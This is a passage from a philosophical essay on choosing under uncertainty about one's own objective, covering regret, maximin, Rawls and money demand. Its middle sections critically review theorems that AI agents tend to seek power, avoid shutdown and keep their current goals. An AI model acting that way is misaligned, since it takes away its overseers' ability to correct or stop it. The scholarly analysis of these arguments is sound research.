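News about the world can also leave an agent worse off. In another of Bade's examples, an agent knows that an event has a 60 per cent chance of happening. It then receives a signal, but a draw from the urn determines whether the signal is accurate or reversed. After either signal, the chance of the event could be almost anything, so the agent may give up a bet that it was right to favour. As a compromise, Bade proposes an agent that keeps to its plans after news about the world but doesn't change its preferences after a coin toss. This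 agent never loses by receiving signals, but it can't use Raiffa's coin.

### Minimax regret depends on the menu

Suppose the trustees can fund a library or a school, and then a theatre also applies. They cannot divide the money or randomise.

| Project | If the founder meant A | If the founder meant B | Largest regret without the theatre | Largest regret with the theatre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library | 6 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
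| School | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Theatre | 0 | 9 | – | 6 |

Under minimax regret, the trustees choose the library when the theatre is not available and the school when it is. The theatre raises the best available value under B from 5 to 9, which adds 4 to the regret of both other projects under B. The library's largest regret was already under B, so it rises by the full 4. The school's largest regret was under A, so it rises only from 3 to 4. In the earlier example of the donor's bonus, a rejected offer changed how the trustees divided their money, whereas here a rejected offer reverses their choice between two projects that have not changed.

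If the trustees can toss a coin between the library and the theatre, the expected values are 3 under A and 6 under B. The coin toss is at least as good as the school under both objectives and reduces the largest regret to 3. But once the coin lands, either project has a largest regret of 6, so the trustees go back to the school.

Suppose the theatre withdraws before the trustees decide. Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, note that it is unclear whether forgone opportunities should still count. If the trustees ignore the theatre once it has withdrawn, they will switch from the school, which they had planned to fund, to the library, although they have learned nothing about the founder. If they still count the theatre, they can keep to their plan, but their decision then depends on a project that nobody can fund. Halpern and Leung show when counting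 forgone opportunities guarantees a form of consistency over time.

### Why an agent might want fewer options

Someone who expects to regret a choice may prefer to have fewer options. *Anticipating Regret* (Sarver 2008) models a person who chooses a menu, then picks an item from it, and only afterwards learns their tastes. The value of an item is its expected utility minus its expected regret, where regret is K times how much less utility the item gives than the one that turns out to be best on the menu.

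Suppose a diner is equally likely to have either of two tastes. Beef is worth 4 under the first taste and 2 under the second, while chicken is worth 1 under the first and 4 under the second. A restaurant that serves only beef is worth 3, and one that serves only chicken is worth 2.5. If a restaurant serves both, the diner orders beef and has an even chance of a shortfall of 2 relative to chicken, so the restaurant is worth 3 − K. Adding chicken makes the menu worse even though the diner never orders it. If K is above 0.5, the diner would prefer the restaurant that serves only chicken to the one that serves both.

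This violates Kreps's condition that a menu is at least as good as any part of it. But unlike minimax regret, Sarver's model never changes what the diner orders. The value of a menu M is

V(M) = (1 + K) × (highest expected utility of any item on M) − K × (expected utility of the best item on M under each taste)

Only the first term depends on what the diner orders, so the diner always chooses the dish with the highest expected utility. A trustee who follows minimax regret has another reason to exclude the theatre from the options, because including it would change their decision.

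Whether this justifies a smaller menu depends on what regret is. Avoiding regret is a real benefit if it is a painful feeling, but if it is only a standard for comparing projects, hiding the theatre's application does nothing for the founder's purpose. Even a diner with a short menu may still regret their choice of restaurant. Sarver treats the model as measuring the extra regret that comes from choosing within a menu. Pennesi's *Between commitment and flexibility* (2021) adds elation when a choice turns out better than the alternatives, which may give people a reason to welcome extra options.

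### Keeping to the original plan

Defenders of maximin have several ways to deal with its inconsistency over time, but each has a drawback. Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two out of three ain't bad*, explains why some drawback is unavoidable. We might want an agent to be free to have any attitude to unknown probabilities, to carry out the plans it makes (dynamic consistency), and to base each choice only on what can still happen (consequentialism). In general, we can have only two of these three.

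One reply is to give up consequentialism and keep to the original plan. The trustees choose X before the toss and stay with it after heads, even though its worst value is now 0. They can then look at the coin without harm. Siniscalchi points out that information never hurts an agent that can commit to a plan, because it can always choose a plan that ignores the information.

The drawback is that the right choice now depends on history. Suppose a second board of trustees takes office just after the coin lands heads. It has the same information, options and rule as the first board, but it made no plan before the toss, so it chooses Y. It is hard to explain why the two boards should act differently. Siniscalchi defends maximin but shares some of the critics' misgivings about this reply.

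### Planning around one's later choices

Another reply keeps consequentialism and gives up dynamic consistency. The agent predicts what it will do later and chooses the best plan it will actually follow, as Robert Strotz proposed in the 1950s. The trustees foresee that they will take Y if they look, so they choose X without looking.

Critics call this information aversion. Siniscalchi replies that the trustees value the information but value commitment more, and that they avoid looking at the coin as a way to commit themselves. If someone offered to bind them to X, they would not mind seeing the coin.

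The effect can be large even when the agent still benefits from information. *Dynamic choice under ambiguity* (Siniscalchi, 2011) describes an agent that sees a signal and then wins a prize if it correctly guesses which of two states is true. With one choice of numbers, the signal is right 80 per cent of the time under every probability distribution in the agent's uncertainty set. The agent can guarantee only a 10 per cent chance of winning without the signal, but could guarantee 80 per cent if it could commit to following the signal. However, whichever signal it sees, some distribution in the set implies that that signal must be wrong. A maximin agent therefore always bets against the signal, and wins only 20 per cent of the time.

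Suppose only one of the two purposes will be able to use the trustees' money next year, and each is equally likely. A contract signed today that pays whichever purpose can use the money is worth 5 under each objective, just like X. If the trustees keep the money until they know which purpose it is, they will spend it on Y, which is worth 4. They would therefore pay up to 1 to give up control of their money, a general resource, whereas trustees who average would never pay to lose this flexibility.

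People seem more willing to give up dynamic consistency than consequentialism. Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues asked subjects to choose between bets on an urn before and after a signal. Most subjects who disliked unknown odds satisfied consequentialism but violated dynamic consistency, while most of those who were neutral about unknown odds satisfied both.

### Rectangular sets

A third reply restricts the uncertainty set so that maximin never leads to conflicting choices. Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, show which sets have this property when the agent is uncertain about probabilities. A set is rectangular if it contains every distribution formed by taking the chances of the next piece of news from one member of the set and the chances of what follows each piece of news from other members. Epstein and Schneider prove that an agent that follows maximin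 at every stage is dynamically consistent if and only if its set is rectangular and it updates each distribution in the set by Bayes' rule.

We can apply this to the trustees by treating the founder's purpose as an unknown fact. In their original set, every distribution gives A the same probability after heads as after tails. A rectangular set must also include a distribution in which the founder meant B if the coin lands heads and A if it lands tails. In that case X always produces nothing, so its worst value before the toss falls from 5 to 0. The trustees then choose Y from the start and have no reason to avoid looking.

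They are now consistent, but they have given up a guaranteed expected 5 to protect against the possibility that the founder's purpose depends on today's toss. Nobody believes that, and it cannot be true, because the founder settled the purpose years ago. The backwards shortcut for computing robust policies had the same error, since it let an opponent claim each year that the founder had meant the other purpose.

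Epstein and Schneider argue that rectangular sets are natural when the uncertainty is about each next step, as in many models of the economy, but they admit that the sets cause trouble in other cases. Suppose an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green, with between 15 and 45 of them blue. A bet on "blue or green" has a known two-thirds chance of winning. If the agent will first learn whether the drawn ball is green, the smallest rectangular set containing its original set lowers the worst-case chance to four ninths. The agent then prefers to bet on "red or green", which has a worst-case chance of one half. Also, a set that is rectangular for one order of learning may not be for another.

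Ceron and Vergopoulos (2020), in *Recursive objective and subjective multiple priors*, defend enlarging the set in this way. Their urn has as many red balls as yellow and as many blue as pink, so a bet on "blue or yellow" has exactly an even chance of winning. But once the agent learns whether the ball is in the red and blue group or the yellow and pink group, the chance of winning could be anything from 0 to 1. Ceron and Vergopoulos think the agent may reasonably take this later ambiguity into account from the start. They keep the original set as a description of the evidence and use the enlarged set only for making choices.

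That separation is sensible, but it doesn't make the enlarged set any more suitable for a fixed objective. Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, find a related difficulty in a model of investment. If the investor doubts only how the economy will change from one period to the next, making a robust plan at the start gives the same answer as working recursively. If the investor is also unsure of a fixed parameter, the two methods give different answers, and the recursive version requires different preferences. An unknown objective is more like the fixed parameter than the changes between periods.

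### Is maximin really cautious?

Some critics reject maximin as a general rule even for single decisions. They argue that it is extremely cautious about which objective is right, but no more cautious than averaging about which outcome will occur. Suppose a lottery has a 1 per cent chance of producing 600 and otherwise produces nothing, whichever purpose the founder meant. Its expected value is 6 under both objectives, so maximin trustees prefer it to an even split that is certain to produce 5, even though the lottery has a 99 per cent chance of leaving them with nothing.

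Yet the same trustees would choose a project worth 3 under both objectives over one worth a billion under A and nothing under B. They would do so however strong the evidence that the founder meant A, as long as B stayed in the set of possible objectives. The critics argue that an agent should express caution by assigning very low utilities to serious losses, and should expect the worst only when it has evidence of an opponent. They accept maximin as a rule of thumb for people who tend to be overconfident.

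This argument is persuasive when only the facts are uncertain. When the objective is uncertain, there is no single utility function to build the caution into. Maximin does not solve that problem, since it also needs a common scale. Its main advantage over averaging is that it does not need credences.

Siniscalchi's defence of maximin is more modest. He argues that if an agent has reflected on its choices and still endorses them, critics who find them embarrassing are only expressing their own preferences. The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein had argued that it makes sense for a smoker to guard against a future craving, but not for an agent to guard against its own decision rule, which it can change. Siniscalchi replies that an agent that disliked the choices the rule prescribes would already have dropped it. He also sees no objective way to separate legitimate urges from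 illegitimate ones.

This defence is reasonable for someone choosing for themselves but less convincing for trustees. Whichever purpose the founder had in mind, looking at the coin and then choosing Y serves it worse in expectation than choosing X without looking, and the trustees' comfort with their rule doesn't compensate for that loss.

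## What theorems about agents with unknown goals show

So far, the case for keeping options open has depended mainly on the chance of learning something before choosing. The common argument for general resources doesn't depend on learning, only on their being useful for nearly anything.

Most of the formal work on whether some means serve nearly every goal concerns artificial agents. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that intelligent agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same means. Bostrom called this the instrumental convergence thesis, and listed the means as survival, keeping one's present goals, clearer thinking, better technology and more resources. He argued in 2012 that many intelligent agents will probably pursue these because they raise an agent's chance of success for "a wide range of final goals and a wide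 range of situations".

This thesis is about many agents that each know their own goal. It generally does not extend to a single agent that is unsure of its goal, unless that agent expects to learn more about it.

### Counting reward functions

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) developed a formal theory of what optimal policies tend to do in Markov decision processes. A simplified version of the video game Pac-Man, from Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), illustrates the idea. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can get either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0, in some order.

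| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

Going right is best in four of the six cases because it leads to two outcomes and going left leads to one. Whenever death is the best outcome, swapping its value with the cherry's produces a case where going right is best, and swapping it with the apple's produces another.

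Turner and colleagues generalise this count. Suppose one action leads to a region that contains a relabelled copy of the region another action leads to, and the agent cannot reach either region in any other way. Then, for every reward function, at least as many of its permutations favour the first action as favour the second. The conditions are easier to meet for agents that care only about their long-run average reward. Such agents tend to avoid being shut down, because shutdown is a single state that they can never leave.

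The paper defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a state s and a discount factor γ, it is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the value of the best policy under the reward function R, and the expectation is over possible reward functions, so power is an average of maxima, like Kreps's formula for menus. The formula subtracts the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect, and the fraction in front turns a discounted total into an average per step. If the reward for each state is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent that has been shut down has a power of 1/2, the expected value of one draw. An agent that can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the better of two draws.

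An action that gives an agent more power can be optimal under fewer reward functions. Suppose ten reward functions are equally likely. A side road yields 1 under nine of them and 0 under the tenth, while a central hub yields 0 under those nine and 20 under the tenth. Nine agents in ten would take the side road, but the hub has the higher average reward, at 2 against 0.9. Turner and colleagues also give an example in which seeking power is suboptimal for most reward functions.

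Their theorems are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. That far-sighted agents will also accumulate resources is only a conjecture in the paper.

### Agents that do not optimise

Real agents rarely find the best policy, so Turner and Tadepalli look at other decision rules. They find that any retargetable rule produces the same pattern. A rule is retargetable, roughly, if permuting its inputs can redirect it from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger one. Even an agent that minimises utility is retargetable. It goes right in four of the six cases in the Pac-Man table, because in those four the outcome worth 0 is a piece of fruit.

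Turner and Tadepalli also consider an agent that chooses each outcome with probability proportional to e raised to the outcome's utility. In the four cases where going right is best, this agent goes right at least 99 per cent of the time. A satisficing agent that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 is never more likely to die than to live. It always survives when death is worth 0, and it survives half the time in the other four cases, where death is one of two acceptable outcomes.

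The tendency grows with the number of options. If going right offers 500 copies of what going left offers, at least 500 times as many permutations favour right as favour left.

An agent that always goes left is not retargetable, and neither is one too incompetent to respond to its rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game with many rooms, the early learning algorithm DQN never learned to leave the first room, so changing the rewards for items could not send it into another. Turner and Tadepalli expect better learning algorithms to be more retargetable, and so to show stronger tendencies of this kind.

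### Power as a set of lotteries

Tarsney wanted results that do not assume an agent adds up discounted rewards over time. The agent cares only about final outcomes, and its randomly drawn utility function must meet three conditions:

- Swapping the utilities of any outcomes gives an equally likely utility function.
- Every region of the space of possible utility functions has some chance of containing the agent's.
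- The chance that the agent is indifferent between all outcomes is zero.

An agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. Tarsney's first four propositions show how each of several definitions of "wider" affects the choice between two paths.

| Path 1 gives more power than path 2 if | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| It offers every lottery that path 2 offers, and more | Takes path 1 more often than not |
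| All of path 2's lotteries lie in the interior of path 1's set | Takes path 1 with probability 1 |
| It offers every lottery that path 2 offers, and more, after a relabelling of outcomes | Takes path 1 at least as often as path 2 |
| After a relabelling, path 2's lotteries lie in the interior of path 1's set | Takes path 1 more often than not |

In the first row, an agent that can get what it wants on path 2 can also get it on path 1, and some agents will want one of the extra lotteries on path 1. In the second row, path 1 improves on path 2 in every direction, so whatever lottery the agent likes best on path 2, path 1 lets it move a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. The agent would also accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach path 1. Tarsney suggests that money might give this kind of power by raising the chance of success at any goal, but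 admits that this involves "quite a bit of idealization".

The result in the third row is weaker because extra lotteries may not make a path more likely to be chosen. Suppose one path leads to outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), and another offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns the first path's only lottery into one that the second path offers, so the second path has more power in this sense. But an agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 takes the first path, and an agent with the opposite preference takes the second. The two preferences are equally likely.

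Even when an agent is more likely to choose the option with more power, that choice may be far from certain. In another of Tarsney's examples, one path lets the agent choose outcome 1 or outcome 2, while the other leads to an even lottery between outcomes 3 and 4. If the four utilities are independent draws from a uniform distribution, 71 per cent of agents take the path with a choice. The rest take the lottery because the average utility of outcomes 3 and 4 is higher than the utility of the better of outcomes 1 and 2.

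### Why power cannot rank every pair of options

Tarsney's fifth proposition is that no complete ranking of decision trees can predict, from these three conditions alone, which of any two trees a random agent is more likely to choose. The proof compares two kinds of control, which are easy to work out for four outcomes.

With the first kind, the agent removes one outcome and gets each of the other three with probability 1/3. With the second, it boosts one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving the other three with 1/6 each. An easily pleased agent, for whom three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0, prefers to remove the bad outcome, which gives an expected utility of 1, compared with 5/6 for boosting a good one. An agent that is hard to please, for whom one outcome is worth 1 and the others 0, prefers to boost the good outcome, which gives 1/2, compared with 1/3 for removing a bad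 one.

In general, removing beats boosting by one sixth of

(sum of the two middle utilities) − (best utility + worst utility)

The agent removes an outcome rather than boosting one if the average utility of its middle two outcomes is closer to that of the best than to that of the worst. If the utilities are independent draws from a uniform distribution, the two choices are equally likely. A population of mostly easily pleased agents will usually remove an outcome, while one of mostly hard-to-please agents will usually boost one. Both populations can satisfy all three of Tarsney's conditions, so which kind of control gives more power depends on the agents' goals.

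Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, avoids this problem. It is at least as good as any other position for every agent that maximises expected utility. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence is more informative about agents with a good chance of near-total control than about agents with many rivals, for whom seeking power is risky and closes off other options, such as a quiet private life.

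### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, splits Bostrom's thesis into the claim that certain things would be useful to have and the claim that they are worth pursuing. Only the second predicts behaviour. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many ends, but Gallow values the time it would take more than the money, and might fail anyway. To say that a superintelligent agent could get rich without having to accept much it doesn't want is already to assume something about its desires.

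To test the second claim, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia with random desires. The values she assigns to different possible worlds are independent, and their probability distributions are all symmetric about the same mean. Gallow also allows Sia to care about how an outcome comes about, so no two acts can lead to exactly the same world. If she wants to calculate the digits of π, for instance, she may not want to stop calculating to gather resources.

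This assumption explains much of the disagreement with Tarsney. The first two rows of Tarsney's table apply only when one path offers everything the other does, which never happens if different paths always lead to different outcomes. In Gallow's model, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of two one-off acts, even if one of them makes her rich.

Biases appear when there are more acts or several stages. The first is towards acts that leave less to chance. An act with a certain result has the value Sia gives to one world, while an act with many possible results has an average of the values she gives to several. Averages of independent values tend to be less extreme, so the certain act is more likely to be the best available, and also more likely to be the worst. Suppose Sia can choose between two certain results and an even lottery over two other worlds, and her values for the four worlds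 are drawn independently from the same normal distribution. She picks each certain result about 35 per cent of the time and the lottery about 30 per cent. Gallow proves that with n acts, each has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being chosen, which is 25 per cent here.

Sia's second bias is towards keeping her desires. Suppose she can either keep them and choose between a and b, or adopt new desires that will make her choose a. She compares one world in which her desires have changed with the better of two worlds in which they have not. If all three values have the same distribution, she keeps her desires two-thirds of the time.

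The third bias is towards choices that allow more choices later. If Sia can take a prize today or wait for one of four others, today's prize has only a one-in-five chance of being her favourite. But this is not a bias towards staying alive. In another of Gallow's cases, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and if she survives she faces the same choice again. Other things being equal, she is more likely to play, because playing leads to more possible choices.

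Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, new technology or resources. Sia, the agent with random desires, might even avoid making herself cleverer, since she can't predict what a cleverer version of herself would choose. Resources may still be useful to her, but random desires alone don't make acquiring them the more likely choice in every decision. That also depends on her other options and what she would give up.

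### What the theorems leave out

Thorstad has made similar criticisms in two papers. One of them, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), observes that money would help with many personal goals. This is no reason to expect someone to rob a bank, even if they could get away with it, because they may also care about other people, fairness and the law. An argument that artificial agents will disempower humanity needs the much stronger claim that they will want power enough to accept that result.

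An earlier theorem by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares concerns resources directly. An agent allocates resources among regions of the universe and adds up the utility it gets from each. If it doesn't care what happens in a region, it will take resources from there whenever it can extract more than it puts in and use the surplus to gain utility elsewhere. If changing the region could lose it at most c in utility, it will still take the resources when the gain elsewhere is more than c. Thorstad finds this unsurprising, and points out that if designers gave great weight to the region where people live, the agent would move resources into it instead.

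The model also covers an averaging agent that is unsure whether a region matters, since a low credence works like a small weight. If the agent has credence 0.1 that the region matters, it expects to lose at most 0.1c by taking the region's resources, so it will take them for a much smaller gain than if it were certain the region mattered.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) concentrates on the theorems of Turner and colleagues. One of its objections replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If the network is big enough to contain a relabelled copy of everything outside, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. Either designers can make agents safe by offering them Dreamland, or a sensible agent would regard these states as much the same, in which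 case the number of states is little guide to what the agent will do.

The second answer seems right, and the problem also affects an agent that wants to treat every outcome alike. If the trustees counted gifts to A on a hundred different dates as a hundred outcomes, treating every outcome alike would be very different from treating A and B alike. An agent therefore needs a reason to count some differences and ignore others before it can be impartial between outcomes.

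Thorstad's other main objection is that permuted goals may not be realistic possibilities. Someone who values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100 would become a robber if the numbers were swapped. But people do not acquire their values at random, so this person was never equally likely to be a robber. Turner and colleagues concede a related point, that designers usually try to specify good rewards. Tarsney does not argue that the goals of real artificial agents will be random either. The theorems describe what to expect when an observer knows almost nothing about an agent's goals, and they become less useful as the observer learns more.

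### From many agents to one

Now suppose Pac-Man is a single agent who is unsure of his own objective. He knows that one outcome is worth 10, one is worth 5 and one is worth 0, but not which is which, so he gives each row of the table a credence of 1/6. Each column averages 5. If Pac-Man maximises the average and will never learn which objective is correct, he has no reason to go right, even though four of the six objectives favour it.

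The same is true whenever an agent's credences treat all outcomes alike. Swapping outcomes x and y turns each possible utility function into another with the same credence, so x and y must have the same average utility. The mean utility function therefore assigns the same value, c, to every outcome. Every lottery then has an expected utility of c, and so does every menu, so being able to choose any outcome is worth no more than having a single option.

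This is consistent with Tarsney's results. Each randomly chosen agent almost certainly prefers some outcomes to others, but these preferences cancel out when one agent averages them. Tarsney's third condition excludes an agent with a flat utility function because such an agent effectively has no final goals.

The result changes if Pac-Man will learn his objective before he chooses between the cherry and the apple. The better fruit is then worth 10 in four cases and 5 in two, so going right is worth 8⅓ on average, while going left is still worth 5. If he will learn his objective with probability q, going right is worth 5 + 3⅓q. If going right also lowers the value by 1 under every objective, it is better than going left only if q is above 0.3.

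Turner and colleagues measure power by finding the best policy for each reward function and then averaging the values of those policies. This average is the value of a position to an agent that does not yet know its objective but is certain to learn it before acting. It is only an upper limit on the position's value to an agent that averages over possible objectives and may not learn the true one in time.

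Tarsney's two kinds of control show the same difference. Suppose an agent knows whether it is easily pleased or hard to please, but not which of four outcomes is the exceptional one.

| What the agent knows about itself | Either kind of control, without learning | Removing an outcome after learning | Boosting an outcome after learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily pleased | 3/4 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

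Without learning, the agent is indifferent between having either kind of control and having none. If it can learn which outcome is exceptional, both kinds are valuable, and which is better depends on its type of objective.

Few agents know so little about their goals. If Pac-Man had evidence that made the mean utilities of the three outcomes 5.1, 5 and 4.9, he would value complete control only 0.1 more than an even lottery over them. This motive for gaining control comes from what he knows about his objective, and it weakens as his credences become more even.

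The trustees know much more than Pac-Man, because both of their possible purposes need money. With credence 0.6 in A, constant returns and no chance of a letter, a second unit of money would be worth 6 to them, compared with 10 if they were sure of A. They would want more money in either case, but uncertainty about the purpose makes it less valuable, because they may spend some of it on the wrong one. If a letter were certain to come and waiting did no harm, this loss would disappear.

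Maximin gives a similar result when the uncertainty set contains every permutation of one utility function. An even lottery over Pac-Man's three outcomes has an expected utility of 5 whichever objective is correct. No lottery can guarantee more than this. Any lottery's expected utility averages 5 across the six objectives, so the lowest of the six values cannot be above 5. If every outcome is available, minimax regret selects the same lottery.

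More options can still help a maximin agent that cannot yet produce an even lottery over the outcomes. Pac-Man is guaranteed 0 if he always goes left, and 2.5 if he always goes right and tosses a coin between the fruits. To guarantee 5, he must go left one time in three and toss the coin otherwise. Once he can do that, further options add nothing unless he will learn his objective. Until then, a machine that picked one of the three outcomes at random would guarantee him as much as complete control would. If he were certain to learn his objective before acting, complete control would guarantee 10, but the machine would still guarantee only 5.

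## Whether general resources serve all objectives equally

Unlike Pac-Man, most people can make the trustees' argument that they want more money because they would need it for any of their possible aims. The best-known argument of this kind comes from political philosophy. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) asks which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know who they would be in it or what they would want from life.

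### Choosing for an unknown plan of life

Rawls calls this imagined situation the original position. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, the parties know general facts about economics, psychology and politics, but not their own class, race, gender, talents or religion. They also do not know their "conception of the good", the aims and commitments that make up their plan of life.

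The parties can still choose because they assume that they want more primary goods rather than fewer. Primary goods are things that Rawls presumes a rational person wants, whatever else they want. He lists rights, liberties and opportunities, income and wealth, and a sense of one's own worth. Some people may not want a larger share, for religious reasons among others. Rawls thinks the parties should ask for more anyway, because nobody will have to accept it.

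In this argument, the parties will learn their aims before they use their share, and asking for a larger share does not delay or reduce anything else they want. An argument for saving money usually lacks these two advantages. If the trustees had both, with a letter certain to arrive and nothing lost by waiting, holding the money would be the best choice under averaging, maximin and minimax regret.

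### Wanting more is separate from fearing the worst

Rawls's parties must also decide how society should divide primary goods. Rawls argues that they would accept inequalities of income and wealth only if these benefit the worst-off group, a rule called the difference principle. Like someone who follows maximin, they would choose as if an enemy were going to assign them their place in society.

Suppose each party chooses between two societies and is equally likely to end up in either half of the chosen society. The figures are units of primary goods.

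| Society | Better-off half | Worse-off half | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less equal | 10 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| More equal | 6 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Someone who follows maximin picks a more equal society than someone who maximises the average, yet both want as many primary goods as they can get. People can also follow maximin without wanting general resources. The trustees do this when they divide the whole fund at once because no letter can come.

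Rawls's maximin compares social positions rather than utility functions, and it measures every position by the same index of primary goods. Rawls therefore does not have to compare one person's satisfaction with another's, but the choice of measure can decide the result, as it did with the mug.

The economist John Harsanyi objected in 1975 that following maximin leads to absurd choices in ordinary life. Someone in New York choosing between a dull, badly paid job there and a much better one in Chicago would have to refuse the Chicago job, because the plane there might crash. In Harsanyi's own version of the original position, the chooser knows everyone's desires but is equally likely to be anyone. This chooser maximises average utility, which is the same as averaging over utility functions with equal credence in each.

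Rawls does not defend maximin as a general rule. It is plausible, he argues, when three conditions hold together:

- The chooser has no reliable probabilities.
- The chooser cares very little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The other options could lead to results that the chooser could hardly accept.

Harsanyi's traveller can look up the risk of a crash and cares a lot about getting a better job, so the example does not meet the conditions. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, adds that the principle of fair distribution and the rule for choice under uncertainty are "two very different things", and argues for the principle without relying on the rule.

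These replies answer the example but leave little need for maximin. If people care only about reaching 4 units, the more equal society satisfies them in either position, while the less equal one satisfies them only in the better-off half. An averaging agent would then choose the more equal society too, whatever its credences. Maximin and averaging can also agree in Rawls's own numerical illustration, which compares three decisions under three possible circumstances. Maximin selects the decision that gains at least $500, which also has the highest average if the circumstances are equally likely, at about $633 against $433 for each of the others.

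Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagree about moral ideals rather than decision theory. Rawls withholds probabilities to express ideals of autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi assigns equal ones to express an ideal of impersonality. *Rawls versus utilitarianism in the light of political liberalism* finds the argument for maximin unconvincing, but adds that summing utilities is only one of many things morality might require. If Moehler is right, much of Rawls's case does not apply to a single agent that is unsure of its objective, because it has nobody to be fair to. The trustees also fail Rawls's conditions, because they have credences and value each extra unit as much as the last.

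### Ways of life that wealth does not help

Other critics reject the claim that everyone has reason to want more primary goods. In *Rawls's Instrumentalism*, Piper summarises two early versions of this objection. In *Moral neutrality and primary goods* (1973), Adina Schwartz argued that parties who prefer more to less would help create a society built on the preference for more wealth. Someone who then discovered she was a socialist would find that society unacceptable. Thomas Nagel argued that the idea of primary goods favours individualistic aims over aims that depend on how people live together. The parties might therefore commit themselves to arrangements that violate their deepest convictions.

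More income and more freedom to move would help a traveller or an art collector, but they may make a village that farms its land in common harder to sustain, because its members can leave more easily. Someone who wants to live in such a village can't solve this by turning down their own share, because the problem comes from what everyone else has. Rawls's point that nobody has to accept a surplus therefore works only when other people's surplus is harmless.

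Piper observes that these objections assume the parties are real people who will later remember their choice and regret it. Rawls describes the original position as a thought experiment, so nobody actually ends up in the wrong society. This answers the objection about regret for Rawls's parties, but actual savers do find out later what they gave up. The bias remains in either case, because the village is just as hard to sustain whether or not anyone remembers choosing.

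Rawls has a better reply, which changes the reason for wanting primary goods. In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (first published in 1971), free people have a highest-order interest in how institutions shape their other interests, and they give priority to their liberty to revise their aims. Primary goods protect that liberty. Rawls also never promised that every way of life would do equally well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, principles of justice limit which aims are reasonable, and Rawls expects people to adjust their aims to their fair share.

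Rawls's argument is a reasonable basis for a constitution, but it is no longer an argument from ignorance, because it gives every party one known objective, the ability to form and change their own aims. If an agent does not already value that ability, Rawls gives it no reason to accumulate anything. Personal security and the absence of social chaos, which the encyclopedia gives as conditions of almost any good life, are also easier to defend as neutral than wealth is.

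### Money as protection against unknown wants

Economists have a narrower argument about how one person chooses to hold their savings. Steven Goldman's *Flexibility and the Demand for Money* (1974) modelled someone choosing between money and other assets before knowing what their preferences will be.

Suppose a person has £100 and is equally likely to want to spend it next month or next year. Money spent at the wrong time is worth nothing to them. A bond pays £110 next year but fetches only £80 if they sell it next month.

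| Asset | If they learn when they want the money | If they must fix the date now |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | £100 | £50 |
| Bond | £95 | £55 |

With learning, cash is worth £100 at either date, while the bond averages £95. Without learning, the person does best to buy the bond and bet on next year, which gives an even chance of £110. The uncertainty is the same in both columns, so only the expectation of learning makes cash the better asset. Jones and Ostroy (1984), in *Flexibility and Uncertainty*, generalise this by relating the value of flexibility to how much information an agent expects to receive. They apply it to holding liquid assets and to delaying irreversible investments.

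Nishimura and Ozaki (2003), in *Liquidity Motives of Holding Money under Investment Risk*, extend their idea to an investor with an unlimited future. The best strategy is to hold money until an investment exceeds some threshold, and greater risk raises the threshold. For example, suppose one offer arrives each year and each year of delay reduces its value by a tenth. If every offer is worth 5, waiting for the next one is worth 4.5, so the investor should accept any offer above that. If offers are equally likely to be worth 0 or 10, waiting for a 10 is worth about 8.2 on average, so an offer of 5 would now be too low. This investor is risk-neutral and knows exactly what the returns are for, so doubt about the objective plays no part in the decision to hold money.

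People hold money against needs they cannot foresee. Telyukova and Visschers (2013), in *Precautionary Money Demand in a Business-Cycle Model*, report that this precautionary demand is significant in the data. But money pays little or no interest, and *Money in General Equilibrium Theory* notes that interest-paying assets may drive it out unless it is cheaper to trade. *On Random Preferences, Future Flexibility and the Demand for Illiquid Assets* extends Goldman's model to include two assets besides money, and finds that even people with unpredictable wants always buy some of the least flexible asset, which has the highest yield, alongside money.

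These models mostly help a person decide what form their wealth should take. Cash and bonds can eventually pay for the same things, but cash can be spent sooner and at lower cost. A reason to move savings from bonds into cash is not a reason to save more, let alone to save instead of pursuing an objective.

### Unequal conversion rates

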